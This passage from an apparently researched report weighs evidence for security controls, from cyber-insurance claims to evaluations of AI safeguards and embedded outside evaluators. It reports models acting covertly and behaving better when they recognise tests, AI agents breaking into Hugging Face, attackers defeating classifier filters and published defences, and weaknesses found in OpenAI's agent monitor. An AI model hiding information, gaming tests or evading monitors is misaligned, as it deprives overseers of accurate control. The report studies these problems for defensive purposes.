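Two insurers also found fewer claims among companies that kept their email in the cloud. At one of them, 0.19 per cent of companies running Microsoft's email software on their own servers had made a claim, compared with 0.14 per cent of those using Microsoft's cloud service and 0.07 per cent of those using Google's. But IBM found that breaches cost more at companies that had moved to the cloud. Both findings could be true, since one concerns how often attacks succeed and the other how much damage they do.

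The studies' results differed most for multi-factor authentication (MFA). Microsoft found that it cut the risk of account takeover by 99 per cent. Google found that confirming a login on a device stopped 94 per cent of phishing attacks and 76 per cent of targeted ones. But in Marsh McLennan's data, companies that used MFA broadly were only 1.44 times less likely to have an incident, the weakest result among the 11 controls that Woods and Seymour compared.

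Microsoft and Google were evaluating their own products, and would probably not have published a study showing that they failed. The numbers also measure different things. An account with MFA may be very hard to break into even if the company that owns it has 50 other accounts without MFA and an unpatched server. Marsh McLennan's clients may also be larger companies that attract more skilled attackers.

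Woods and Seymour concluded that how a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one, and that the evidence doesn't support making specific controls compulsory. This is a problem for any catalogue that consists mostly of tick-boxes, because a company can say it patches its software whether it takes six days or six months to fix a serious flaw.

Woods and Seymour were both affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data appear in the review. They are somewhat reassured that the best-supported measures are routine maintenance rather than commercial products. That is reasonable, but Coalition also alerts its customers to software flaws, so the result doesn't conflict with its interests.

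### The control or the company?

Careful companies adopt many controls at once, so a useless control can look effective. Suppose an insurer covers 500 well-run companies, of which 2 per cent have an incident each year, and 500 badly run ones, of which 8 per cent do. If 400 of the well-run companies and 100 of the badly run ones adopt a new control that does nothing, 3.2 per cent of adopters will have an incident each year, compared with 6.8 per cent of the other companies.

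| | Companies | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the control | 500 | 16 | 3.2% |
| Without the control | 500 | 34 | 6.8% |

The signal strength is 6.8 ÷ 3.2, or 2.1, nearly as high as the real figure for fixing high-severity flaws within a week. Marsh McLennan tested each control without adjusting for the others, and warned that the controls tend to occur together.

Some evidence suggests that this problem is real. In one study in Woods and Seymour's review, 69 per cent of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without. MFA helps keep criminals out, but it has no obvious use once they have locked the files. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies with MFA are better at security in general, and so better at recovering.

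Marsh McLennan's newer analysis, *Cybersecurity signals*, covers thousands of organisations (Help Net Security, 2025). It found that organisations which practise responding to a breach are 13 per cent less likely to have a serious incident (Marsh McLennan, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, 2025). Although a response plan is for use after a breach, practising it may help staff to stop an intrusion before it becomes serious. It may also lead companies to improve their other defences, which is Marsh's own explanation. Alternatively, the companies that practise may already have been more careful.

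*Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) found that several measures drawn from a company's customer reviews helped to predict its cyber risk. Good reviews don't prevent attacks, but a company that looks after its customers may also look after its servers, or the reviews may partly reflect the company's size.

Company size usually distorts the results in the other direction, making controls look less effective than they are. Large companies can afford more controls, but they also have more computers to attack and more money to steal. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security measures to the analysis explained only another 3 per cent. Banks and other financial firms invest heavily in the leading controls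 and still suffer many attacks because criminals target them.

This could explain one of the oddest figures in the 2023 analysis. Requiring MFA for all administrator accounts had a signal strength of 0.85, meaning companies that required it had more incidents than companies that didn't. MFA is unlikely to have caused the extra incidents. Companies with more to protect may have been more likely to require it, or the difference may have been due to chance. In *SoK*, Woods and Böhme warn more generally that simple statistical relationships can give spurious results about security.

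### Companies and losses that never appear

By 2025, between 90 and 100 per cent of the companies in Marsh McLennan's data had MFA, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk*. It is nearly impossible to learn from claims whether having MFA helps when almost no companies lack it. The newer analysis could only compare types of MFA, and found that companies using phishing-resistant MFA were 9 per cent less likely to have a breach than those using other types.

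Insurers turn away some companies with weak security controls. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for an insurance industry think tank, describes an airport that Allianz refused to insure, partly because it didn't use MFA for remote access. Refusing was probably sensible, but if hackers attack that airport next year, the loss won't appear in Allianz's claims data.

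Many other companies never apply. Only about 10 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses worldwide have cyber insurance. Pain and Romanosky's report also describes a study of one large American broker's data from 2019 to 2022, which found that riskier companies were more likely to buy insurance. Because of this selection bias, a control's apparent effect among insured companies may not hold for the rest.

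An insurance policy normally has a deductible, the part of any loss that the company must pay itself, so companies have little reason to claim for smaller losses. If the deductible is $25,000, a control that cuts the typical loss from $80,000 to $20,000 will appear in claims data to prevent incidents altogether. Good monitoring software can appear to increase incidents, because a company without it may never notice that somebody has stolen its data.

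Insurers may also pay a claim without finding out what went wrong. Pain and Romanosky note that the specialists who respond to attacks sometimes avoid writing formal reports because of legal risks. The insurer then knows that the company said it had a control and that hackers got in, but not whether the control failed or the hackers went around it.

### How to separate the two

The simplest improvement is a quasi-experiment that compares companies that differ in one control but have the same others. In the example of the useless control, the apparent benefit disappears when analysts compare well-run companies only with other well-run companies. Analysts can't directly measure how well a company is run, so they have to rely on stand-ins such as how quickly it patches its software.

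Analysts could also follow the same company before and after it adopts a control, which removes constant differences between companies. But companies often improve their security just after an attack. Their next year would probably have been better anyway, because the last one was unusually bad.

A more informative check is to compare break-ins by how the hackers got in. If MFA works, companies that adopt it should have fewer break-ins through stolen passwords, but about as many through unpatched software. If both fall by the same amount, the companies probably improved in other ways at the same time. Insurers often know how the hackers got in. In 2024, 45 per cent of Coalition's ransomware claims with a known starting point began with a company's virtual private network, which staff use to connect from outside.

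Insurers could learn still more from their own rules. If an insurer decides in January to require a new control at each customer's next renewal, companies that renew in February must adopt it ten months before those that renew in December. A company's renewal date has little to do with how careful it is, so the insurer could compare the two groups' claims during those ten months, as long as it also kept track of customers who left to avoid the requirement.

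The best evidence would come from a randomised trial in which an insurer offered to install a control free for a random half of its small customers. If 1 per cent of companies claim each year and the control halves that, the insurer would need about 4,700 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference after a year. A large insurer could manage this. Woods and Seymour found no such trial of a control across whole companies. They argue that correlations are still a reliable guide when they agree with technical knowledge. This seems right for patching, because the ways hackers exploit unpatched flaws are well understood.

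### The price of a wrong answer

In 2022, International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy. Criminals had attacked ICS with ransomware in December 2020, using an administrator's username and password. ICS told Travelers about the attack and said it had since improved its security.

According to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, ICS answered yes on the form when asked whether it "requires multi-factor authentication for administrative or privileged access". Its chief executive and a person responsible for its network security signed the application. Travelers issued the policy in April, for $1 million according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022).

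In May, criminals attacked ICS with ransomware again. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used MFA only to protect its firewall, not its servers. In July, Travelers sued and asked the court to cancel the policy, as Insurance Journal reported in *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). Travelers said it would never have issued the policy if it had known.

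The case ended within two months. In August ICS and Travelers jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the beginning, with no cover for any past or future claim, and each side paid its own legal costs (Insurance Journal, 2022). The court never ruled on whether ICS had made a false statement. Taft, also a law firm, had thought Travelers might struggle to win that argument. Firewalls have administrators too, so somebody at ICS may have thought "yes" was an accurate enough answer.

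ICS lost its cover over one answer on a form, whereas the harshest penalty in the OECD's rules for the Hiroshima reports is removal from the list. The threat of losing a payout gives companies a reason to answer carefully, but they also have a reason to say yes, because answering "no" may leave them unable to get insurance. Travelers apparently discovered the problem only after the attack, so ICS might have renewed its policy for years with the same answer if nobody had broken in.

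Wrong answers also distort the statistics. Suppose 8 per cent of companies without MFA have an incident and 2 per cent of companies with it do, so the true signal strength is 4. If a quarter of the companies that claim to have MFA don't have it, the incident rate in the "yes" group rises to 3.5 per cent and the signal strength falls to 2.3. This may be one reason why MFA looked so weak in Marsh McLennan's data.

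Correcting only the wrong answers that an insurer discovers after a claim would be worse. Suppose 1,000 companies say they have a useless control, 100 of them wrongly, and 5 per cent of both those with the control and those without it file a claim. The insurer investigates the 50 claims, finds five wrong answers and moves those companies to the "no" group. Every company in that group has then had an incident, so the useless control gets a signal strength of 22. To avoid this, an insurer would have to check a random sample of its customers, including those that never claim.

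Lawton (2022) suggested in *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations* that the Travelers case could change how insurers treat companies' answers about their own security. Many insurers now scan customers' systems from the outside, but these scans miss most of what happens inside a network. The study of the broker's data found that insurers relied mainly on companies' own answers when choosing customers, even though outside security scores may have predicted claims better. Most of the contracts in that study predate the Travelers case, so practice may have improved since.

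### What AI insurers know so far

AI insurers don't yet have comparable data. Most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). If an AI agent leaks customer records, the insurer may record the loss as a cyber claim. In November 2026, the insurer Allianz Commercial warned that confirmed AI claims understate exposure for this reason (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*).

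*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that only use AI hardly appear. Such public lists also leave out companies that had no incident, so nobody can calculate the equivalent of a signal strength from them.

Insurers' questions about AI safeguards are also at an early stage. A member of an American association of financial advisers told IAPP that insurers were considering whether applicants have AI policies, control access to data and train their staff (*How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*). He couldn't confirm that AI governance was yet a standard criterion for cover.

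Some specialist insurers test the AI system itself. Armilla, which sells AI insurance, says it examines a system's design, training data and controls, and argues that past claims are backward-looking. It has a commercial interest in that argument, but AI systems do change faster than claims accumulate. Still, test scores are a proxy, and an insurer can find out whether systems with better scores cause fewer losses only by recording scores and comparing them with later claims.

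Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents. Their draft list of what it should record includes the type of system, the harm, the estimated loss and the cause, but doesn't specifically include the safeguards that were running at the time. They separately recommend that insurers ask customers about safeguards and use them to set prices. To learn which safeguards work, someone would have to link those answers to the incident records and add the customers who had no incident. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would gain from a larger market, but a shared database would also help its competitors.

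Major cyber insurers did not form a partnership to share data until 2021. AI insurers may not need to wait as long for evidence. Brokers produced most of the insurance studies that Woods and Seymour found, because they can pool claims from several insurers, and the rest came from two insurers less than eight years old. The main requirement seems to be recording safeguards properly from the start.

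Even good claims data would cover only some harms. Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently limit AI policies to tens of millions of dollars and exclude some large failures that could affect many customers at once. Claims data could eventually show which safeguards stop a customer service agent from promising refunds that don't exist, but probably not which ones prevent rare disasters.

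## Outside checks and tests of AI safety practices

Insurers usually learn how well a customer's safeguards worked after something has gone wrong. Outsiders can examine an AI developer's safeguards sooner by reading what the company publishes, working inside the company, or attacking the safeguards. Different groups have tried each of these methods since 2025.

### What 16 companies promised the White House

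In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Apple, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having outsiders attack their models and protecting their *model weights*, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024. They split the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored each company 1 or 0 on each, for a total of 480 judgements. A company earned a 1 only if it had published enough to show that it met the indicator. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count.

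Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76 per cent. The whole team then settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. Some of the disagreement arose because some commitments were vague, such as "advancing privacy".

Companies scored an average of 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest with 13, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. Results for individual promises varied even more.

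| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with governments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies like to describe what their models can do, so they would probably have done so without promising to. The commitment on labelling AI-generated images and sound had the highest average score, 92 per cent, but half of the companies got full marks despite having no models that produced either.

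Protection of model weights had the lowest average, at 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The study also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) The companies had promised to protect their weights, but not to publish how they did it, and a company has good reasons not to publish details of its insider threat programme, since insiders could read them. Wang and colleagues also note that some of the companies largely don't develop models, so they may have few weights to protect. A zero could therefore mean that a company has poor security, good security that it doesn't disclose, or few weights to protect.

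A company's silence is stronger evidence that it broke some promises than others. The companies also promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and eight of them scored zero on that commitment. A reward attracts reports only if people know about it, so a company that offered one would want to advertise it. Most of those eight companies therefore probably had no such scheme for their AI systems.

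A score of 1 has problems too, because it usually means only that the company said it did something. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations. Wang and colleagues believed that encryption on Meta's platforms prevented the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they gave Meta the point because they had decided to credit any constructive step. A few points have stronger support. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements giving the US government's AI Safety Institute access to their models, and the institute could have contradicted them if they hadn't.

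Even the easiest claim, that a practice exists, still depends mostly on self-reports. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The forum may have helped its members keep their promises, or its members may simply be large developers with more staff to write public documents.

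### Letting evaluators inside

Outsiders usually need to see things that companies don't publish to learn whether a practice runs as described. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing came too late to catch problems such as the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. It also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. If a company monitors only some of the places where it uses a model, nobody can discover this by questioning the model. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but the argument is sound.

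Anthropic gave outside evaluators the most access. In October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had cited in its Hiroshima report. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has six researchers. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

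OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. METR also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire studies how models process information internally. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some.

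The terms differ in ways that affect what the public can learn.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
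| What the company can remove | Information in categories set in advance, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Whether the evaluator can comment on removals | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes further limits. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI turned down. Transluce will also study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results. That restriction is awkward because, as Apollo Research points out, some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. The full findings will go to a safety committee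 of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo has agreed not to publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an engineer mentions that staff often switch off a monitor, for example, Apollo would need to find this in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but employees may be the only people who know about some problems.

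Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that OpenAI had fallen short of a promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that.

### What the evaluators have published

By early December 2026, none of the four assessors appeared to have published findings from OpenAI's new arrangements, which had barely begun. METR had already published two documents from its work at Anthropic.

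The longer one, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), estimates how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is important for judging how much risk lies ahead, but it isn't evidence of whether a safeguard works.

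METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. That would have tested a practice directly, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

Readers also can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its broadest conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

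The redactions are hard to reconcile with the terms Anthropic announced in October, which let it remove only information in narrow categories. METR writes that Anthropic could redact anything non-public from this assessment. The work started in August, so it may have fallen under an older agreement. If so, later reports should contain more of the evidence.

For now, people who read the assessment have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR has shown that it will disagree with the company. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It thought the report itself did not justify the conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey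 with badly framed questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The OECD's staff would have had no reason to look for such a mistake, because they don't check the substance of what companies submit.

METR's second document from November comes closer to checking whether a practice runs as described. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for models that could automate research. The threshold is only useful if somebody notices when a model crosses it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A catalogue entry that reads "we have capability thresholds" would not show this kind of disagreement.

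The best example of checking a safeguard in operation is a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found several vulnerabilities in the system as it stood up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. A company could truthfully have written "we monitor our internal agents" before, during and after the exercise, so that statement alone would not have revealed the vulnerabilities or whether they had been fixed.

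### Who pays, and who can say no

METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic itself said it would be better for evaluators to be funded from a pool or by governments.

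Besides money, job prospects and the need for future access can put pressure on evaluators. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies (Bot Mutiny lists both among its points on process). METR still criticised the redactions, but an evaluator with fewer other projects might find that harder.

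Companies can also decline to take part. In September 2026 Anthropic chose not to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). An AI evaluator can usually examine only what a company agrees to show it, unlike American accident investigators, who don't need an airline's permission to examine a crash. A company that expects a bad result can offer access to something else, which creates a selection bias that even a very good evaluator can't correct.

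### 831 measures and no grades

None of the checks so far shows that a safeguard reduces harm. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, collects 831 proposed measures. Its original database gave each measure an identifier, a name and, in most cases, a description, but had no field for whether anyone had tested the measure or what they found.

The researchers defined a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk" and included only measures that met the definition. They could only judge whether a measure might reduce a risk, because their sources were lists of proposals. Inclusion therefore doesn't show that any of the 831 measures work. Four of the 13 documents didn't link their measures to particular risks.

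A measure that appears often is not necessarily well supported. Two government documents, one British and one American, supplied 373 of the 831 measures, or 45 per cent. Splitting a recommendation into five parts, rather than writing it as a single long paragraph, also adds five entries to the database instead of one.

This doesn't make the map a failure, because its makers wanted to organise a confusing field, not grade it. But it does mean that *International AI Safety Report 2026* could draw on long lists of safeguards and still describe their real-world effectiveness as a gap in the evidence.

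### Three safeguards that researchers tested

There is better evidence about how some safeguards perform in tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built for its chatbot. One checks users' messages for requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, and the other checks the model's answers for such help.

Anthropic sent 10,000 computer-generated attacks to the same model with and without the filters. The success rate fell from 86 per cent without the filters to 4.4 per cent with them, so the filters stopped about 95 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Running the model with the filters took 23.7 per cent more computing power, and the model refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. That many extra refusals may be acceptable for a filter against chemical weapons but would be too many for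 a filter against minor harms such as rude jokes.

A catalogue of safeguards needs results like this one, which report a baseline, an outcome and the safeguard's drawbacks. But computer-generated attacks may be easier to stop than human ones. Anthropic had also offered cash prizes to people who could defeat an earlier version of the filters. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. However, that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a more practical version, and 339 people tried. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a method that worked on every level.

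Both results are useful, but they come from different versions of the filters. A careless catalogue could easily combine them into one entry: "withstood 3,000 hours of expert attacks and refuses only 0.38 per cent more requests".

The filters have since become more efficient. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers report that a newer system refuses 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and that attackers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it.

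The second test concerns a model's own behaviour rather than its users'. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) worked with OpenAI to train two models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from the people they were working for. The models learned to recall and reason about a set of written rules before acting. The researchers then tested versions with and without this training on 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

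Even after a thirtyfold reduction, the models sometimes misbehaved seriously. They also often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers altered this reasoning to make the models more or less aware of being tested, and found that the models acted covertly less often when they were more aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at spotting tests.

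In the third test, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as safety researchers at Anthropic and design the safeguards. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

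This could make evidence about safeguards much cheaper to produce. A clearinghouse usually waits for somebody to get a grant and run a trial, whereas agents could try many safeguards on many models and record every failure. But the agents had a clear score to improve, and the models were much smaller than those that hundreds of millions of people use. The word "well-characterized" in the title matters because of Goodhart's law. Agents could lower a rough score for sycophancy without making the model much more honest. Before anyone relied on the agents' methods in a large model, the methods would have to pass tests that the agents had never seen, ideally written by someone else.

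Developers ran or helped to run all three tests. In education, studies that developers conducted or paid for found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did. Nobody seems to know the equivalent figure for AI safeguards. The best reason to trust these three tests is that each reports a weakness or a limit, which a company interested only in publicity could have left out.

### Models that know they are in a test

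A language model, unlike a filter that reads requests, might behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model never misleads people when it recognises a test, but does so in 10 per cent of all other cases. If it recognises half of all tests, it will mislead testers 5 per cent of the time. Now suppose the company tries a new kind of training whose only effect is to raise the share of tests the model recognises to 95 per cent. The measured rate will fall to 0.5 per cent, and the training will seem to have removed nine tenths of the problem, even though the model will still mislead ordinary users in 10 per cent of cases.

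Comparing the model with and without the training doesn't help here, because the training changes how the model responds to being tested. A randomised trial that measured behaviour only in tests would have the same flaw.

Besides the study of o3 and o4-mini, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites further joint work with OpenAI showing that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. This is one reason Apollo wants to observe models during training and while they do real work inside the company.

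Models' awareness of being tested doesn't always increase with each new release. Nexairi Mentis, summarising a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. Researchers can make tests more realistic, such as by basing them on real tasks, or look for signs of recognition inside the model. They can also compare test results with a sample of the model's ordinary work. This is probably the most convincing check, but it requires the company's cooperation.

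### Attackers who read the paper

People who misuse AI systems adapt to new defences, as hackers do, but a study usually tests a safeguard against attacks that already exist.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attacks on language models. The original papers for most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers designed attacks specifically for each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

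Many of the original results were probably accurate for the attacks their authors tried. But a catalogue of them would have listed 12 measured effects, most of them large, and a company that chose a defence from it would have been badly misled. This is worse than having no figures, because a buyer who sees "blocks 99 per cent of attacks" has less reason to run their own tests.

Safeguards can still stop most people who misuse chatbots, who mostly lack the skill and computing power that Nasr and colleagues had. But their result does mean that a safeguard needs another test after attackers have had time to learn how it works. The public challenge to Anthropic's filters was roughly such a test, and it found a weakness that thousands of computer-generated attacks could not have revealed on their own.

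### Results about last season's model

Even an accurate result may describe a system that no longer exists. METR published its review of Anthropic's February report in May, and its review of the July models in November. The exercise with Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI then changed the system. OpenAI has released several generations of models since o3 and o4-mini.

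Results for some safety practices should last longer than results for others. A filter outside the model can stay in place when the company replaces the model, although a more capable model might give harmful help in forms the filter doesn't recognise. Training against covert behaviour has to start again with each model, and the next one may respond differently. Researchers can learn more from seeing a method work on five successive models than from running one larger test on a single model. AI companies could repeat a test five times within a couple of years, which education researchers rarely get to do.

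Independent testing can be slower than internal testing. A company can rerun its own tests on a new model in a day, but an outside evaluator may have to negotiate access, pass security checks, do the work and wait for redactions. Embedded evaluators might reduce the delay, since they would already be inside the company when it trains its next model. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

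### Incidents without a rate

Tests of AI safeguards would matter less if good data existed on harm in actual use. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, is a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023.

It is hard to say whether AI became more dangerous in 2024. If people used AI twice as much as the year before, incidents per use fell by 22 per cent. If they used it only 20 per cent more, incidents per use rose by 30 per cent. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI, which could have raised the count on its own.

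The numerator is uncertain too. The Hugging Face break-in involved many agents, and a database could reasonably list it as one incident or several. A scam that uses a cloned voice may never appear, because the victim doesn't know that AI was involved or is too embarrassed to tell anyone. As in cybersecurity, better monitoring can also raise the count.

News reports rarely mention which safeguards were running. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, a reporter may be able to name the model but probably won't know which version of the filter was in use or whether it raised an alarm.

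AI companies hold much of the missing data. They know how many conversations they handle, which safeguards were on and how often those safeguards intervened. They don't always know what happened to the user afterwards, and for some harms nobody will know. METR's team at Anthropic may be able to see the information the company does have, and its agreement with the company covers incidents as well as safety practices.

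## How an AI safety catalogue could produce evidence

A catalogue could ask AI companies for their data on safeguards and incidents, in a form that lets readers judge whether a practice works. Its entries would have to be much more specific than those in the OECD's catalogues, and somebody would have to check them.

### One entry, written twice

Larkfield is an invented company that sells AI agents for organising business files. The agents sometimes delete files customers wanted to keep, so Larkfield has a second AI model check the agents' commands. In a typical catalogue, its entry might read: "We use multi-layered safeguards to prevent harmful actions by our agents. All agent activity is monitored in real time, and incidents have fallen substantially."

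In a catalogue built to produce evidence, Larkfield would fill in a form like this one. All the details are invented too.

| Field | Larkfield's entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Exact practice | A second model reads each command that would delete or overwrite a file, and blocks it if the customer did not ask for it |
| System and version | File Agent 4.1 with Checker 2.0 |
| Date | Trial in June 2026; the entry lapses when Larkfield replaces either model |
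| Share of use covered | 64% of tasks; customers who reach the agent through other companies' software do not get the checker |
| Comparison | 4,800 accounts, of which a random half got the checker a month early |
| Outcome or proxy | Outcome: the agent deleted or overwrote a file that the customer confirms they wanted |
| Denominator | One randomly chosen task per account, so 2,400 in each group |
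| Result with uncertainty | 27 incidents with the checker (1.1%) and 51 without (2.1%); the difference is 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7 |
| Cost | Tasks took 6% longer, and the checker wrongly stopped 31 harmless ones |
| Failures | In 8 of the 27 incidents the checker had crashed and the agent carried on; a trial of Checker 1.0 in March found no clear difference |
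| Who measured | Larkfield's staff, following a plan filed on 18 May |
| Who checked | An outside auditor compared the figures with the logs of 200 random accounts; nobody has repeated the trial |

The checker looks worse here than in the short version. It prevents only about half of the incidents, and it covers 64 per cent of tasks rather than "all agent activity". But another company could now decide whether the checker is worth the delay, and would know to make its own agent stop if the checker crashes.

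Researchers have already proposed many of these fields. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons. It covers the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting how often safeguards block harmless requests and giving separate results for each major way a model is offered, since safeguards may differ between platforms. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published a template of questions for testing safeguards against misuse.

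The outcome field is probably the easiest to get wrong. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) points out that researchers often choose outcomes that a digital platform already records. Counting blocked commands would have been easiest for Larkfield, but that number measures how often the checker intervenes, not how many files it protected. When a company can only use a proxy, it should explain how the proxy relates to the harm, as the checklist in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends.

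### A grade for each claim

A complete form can still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues note that their own standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. Reviewers would therefore have to grade the evidence separately for each of the four claims a reader might take from an entry.

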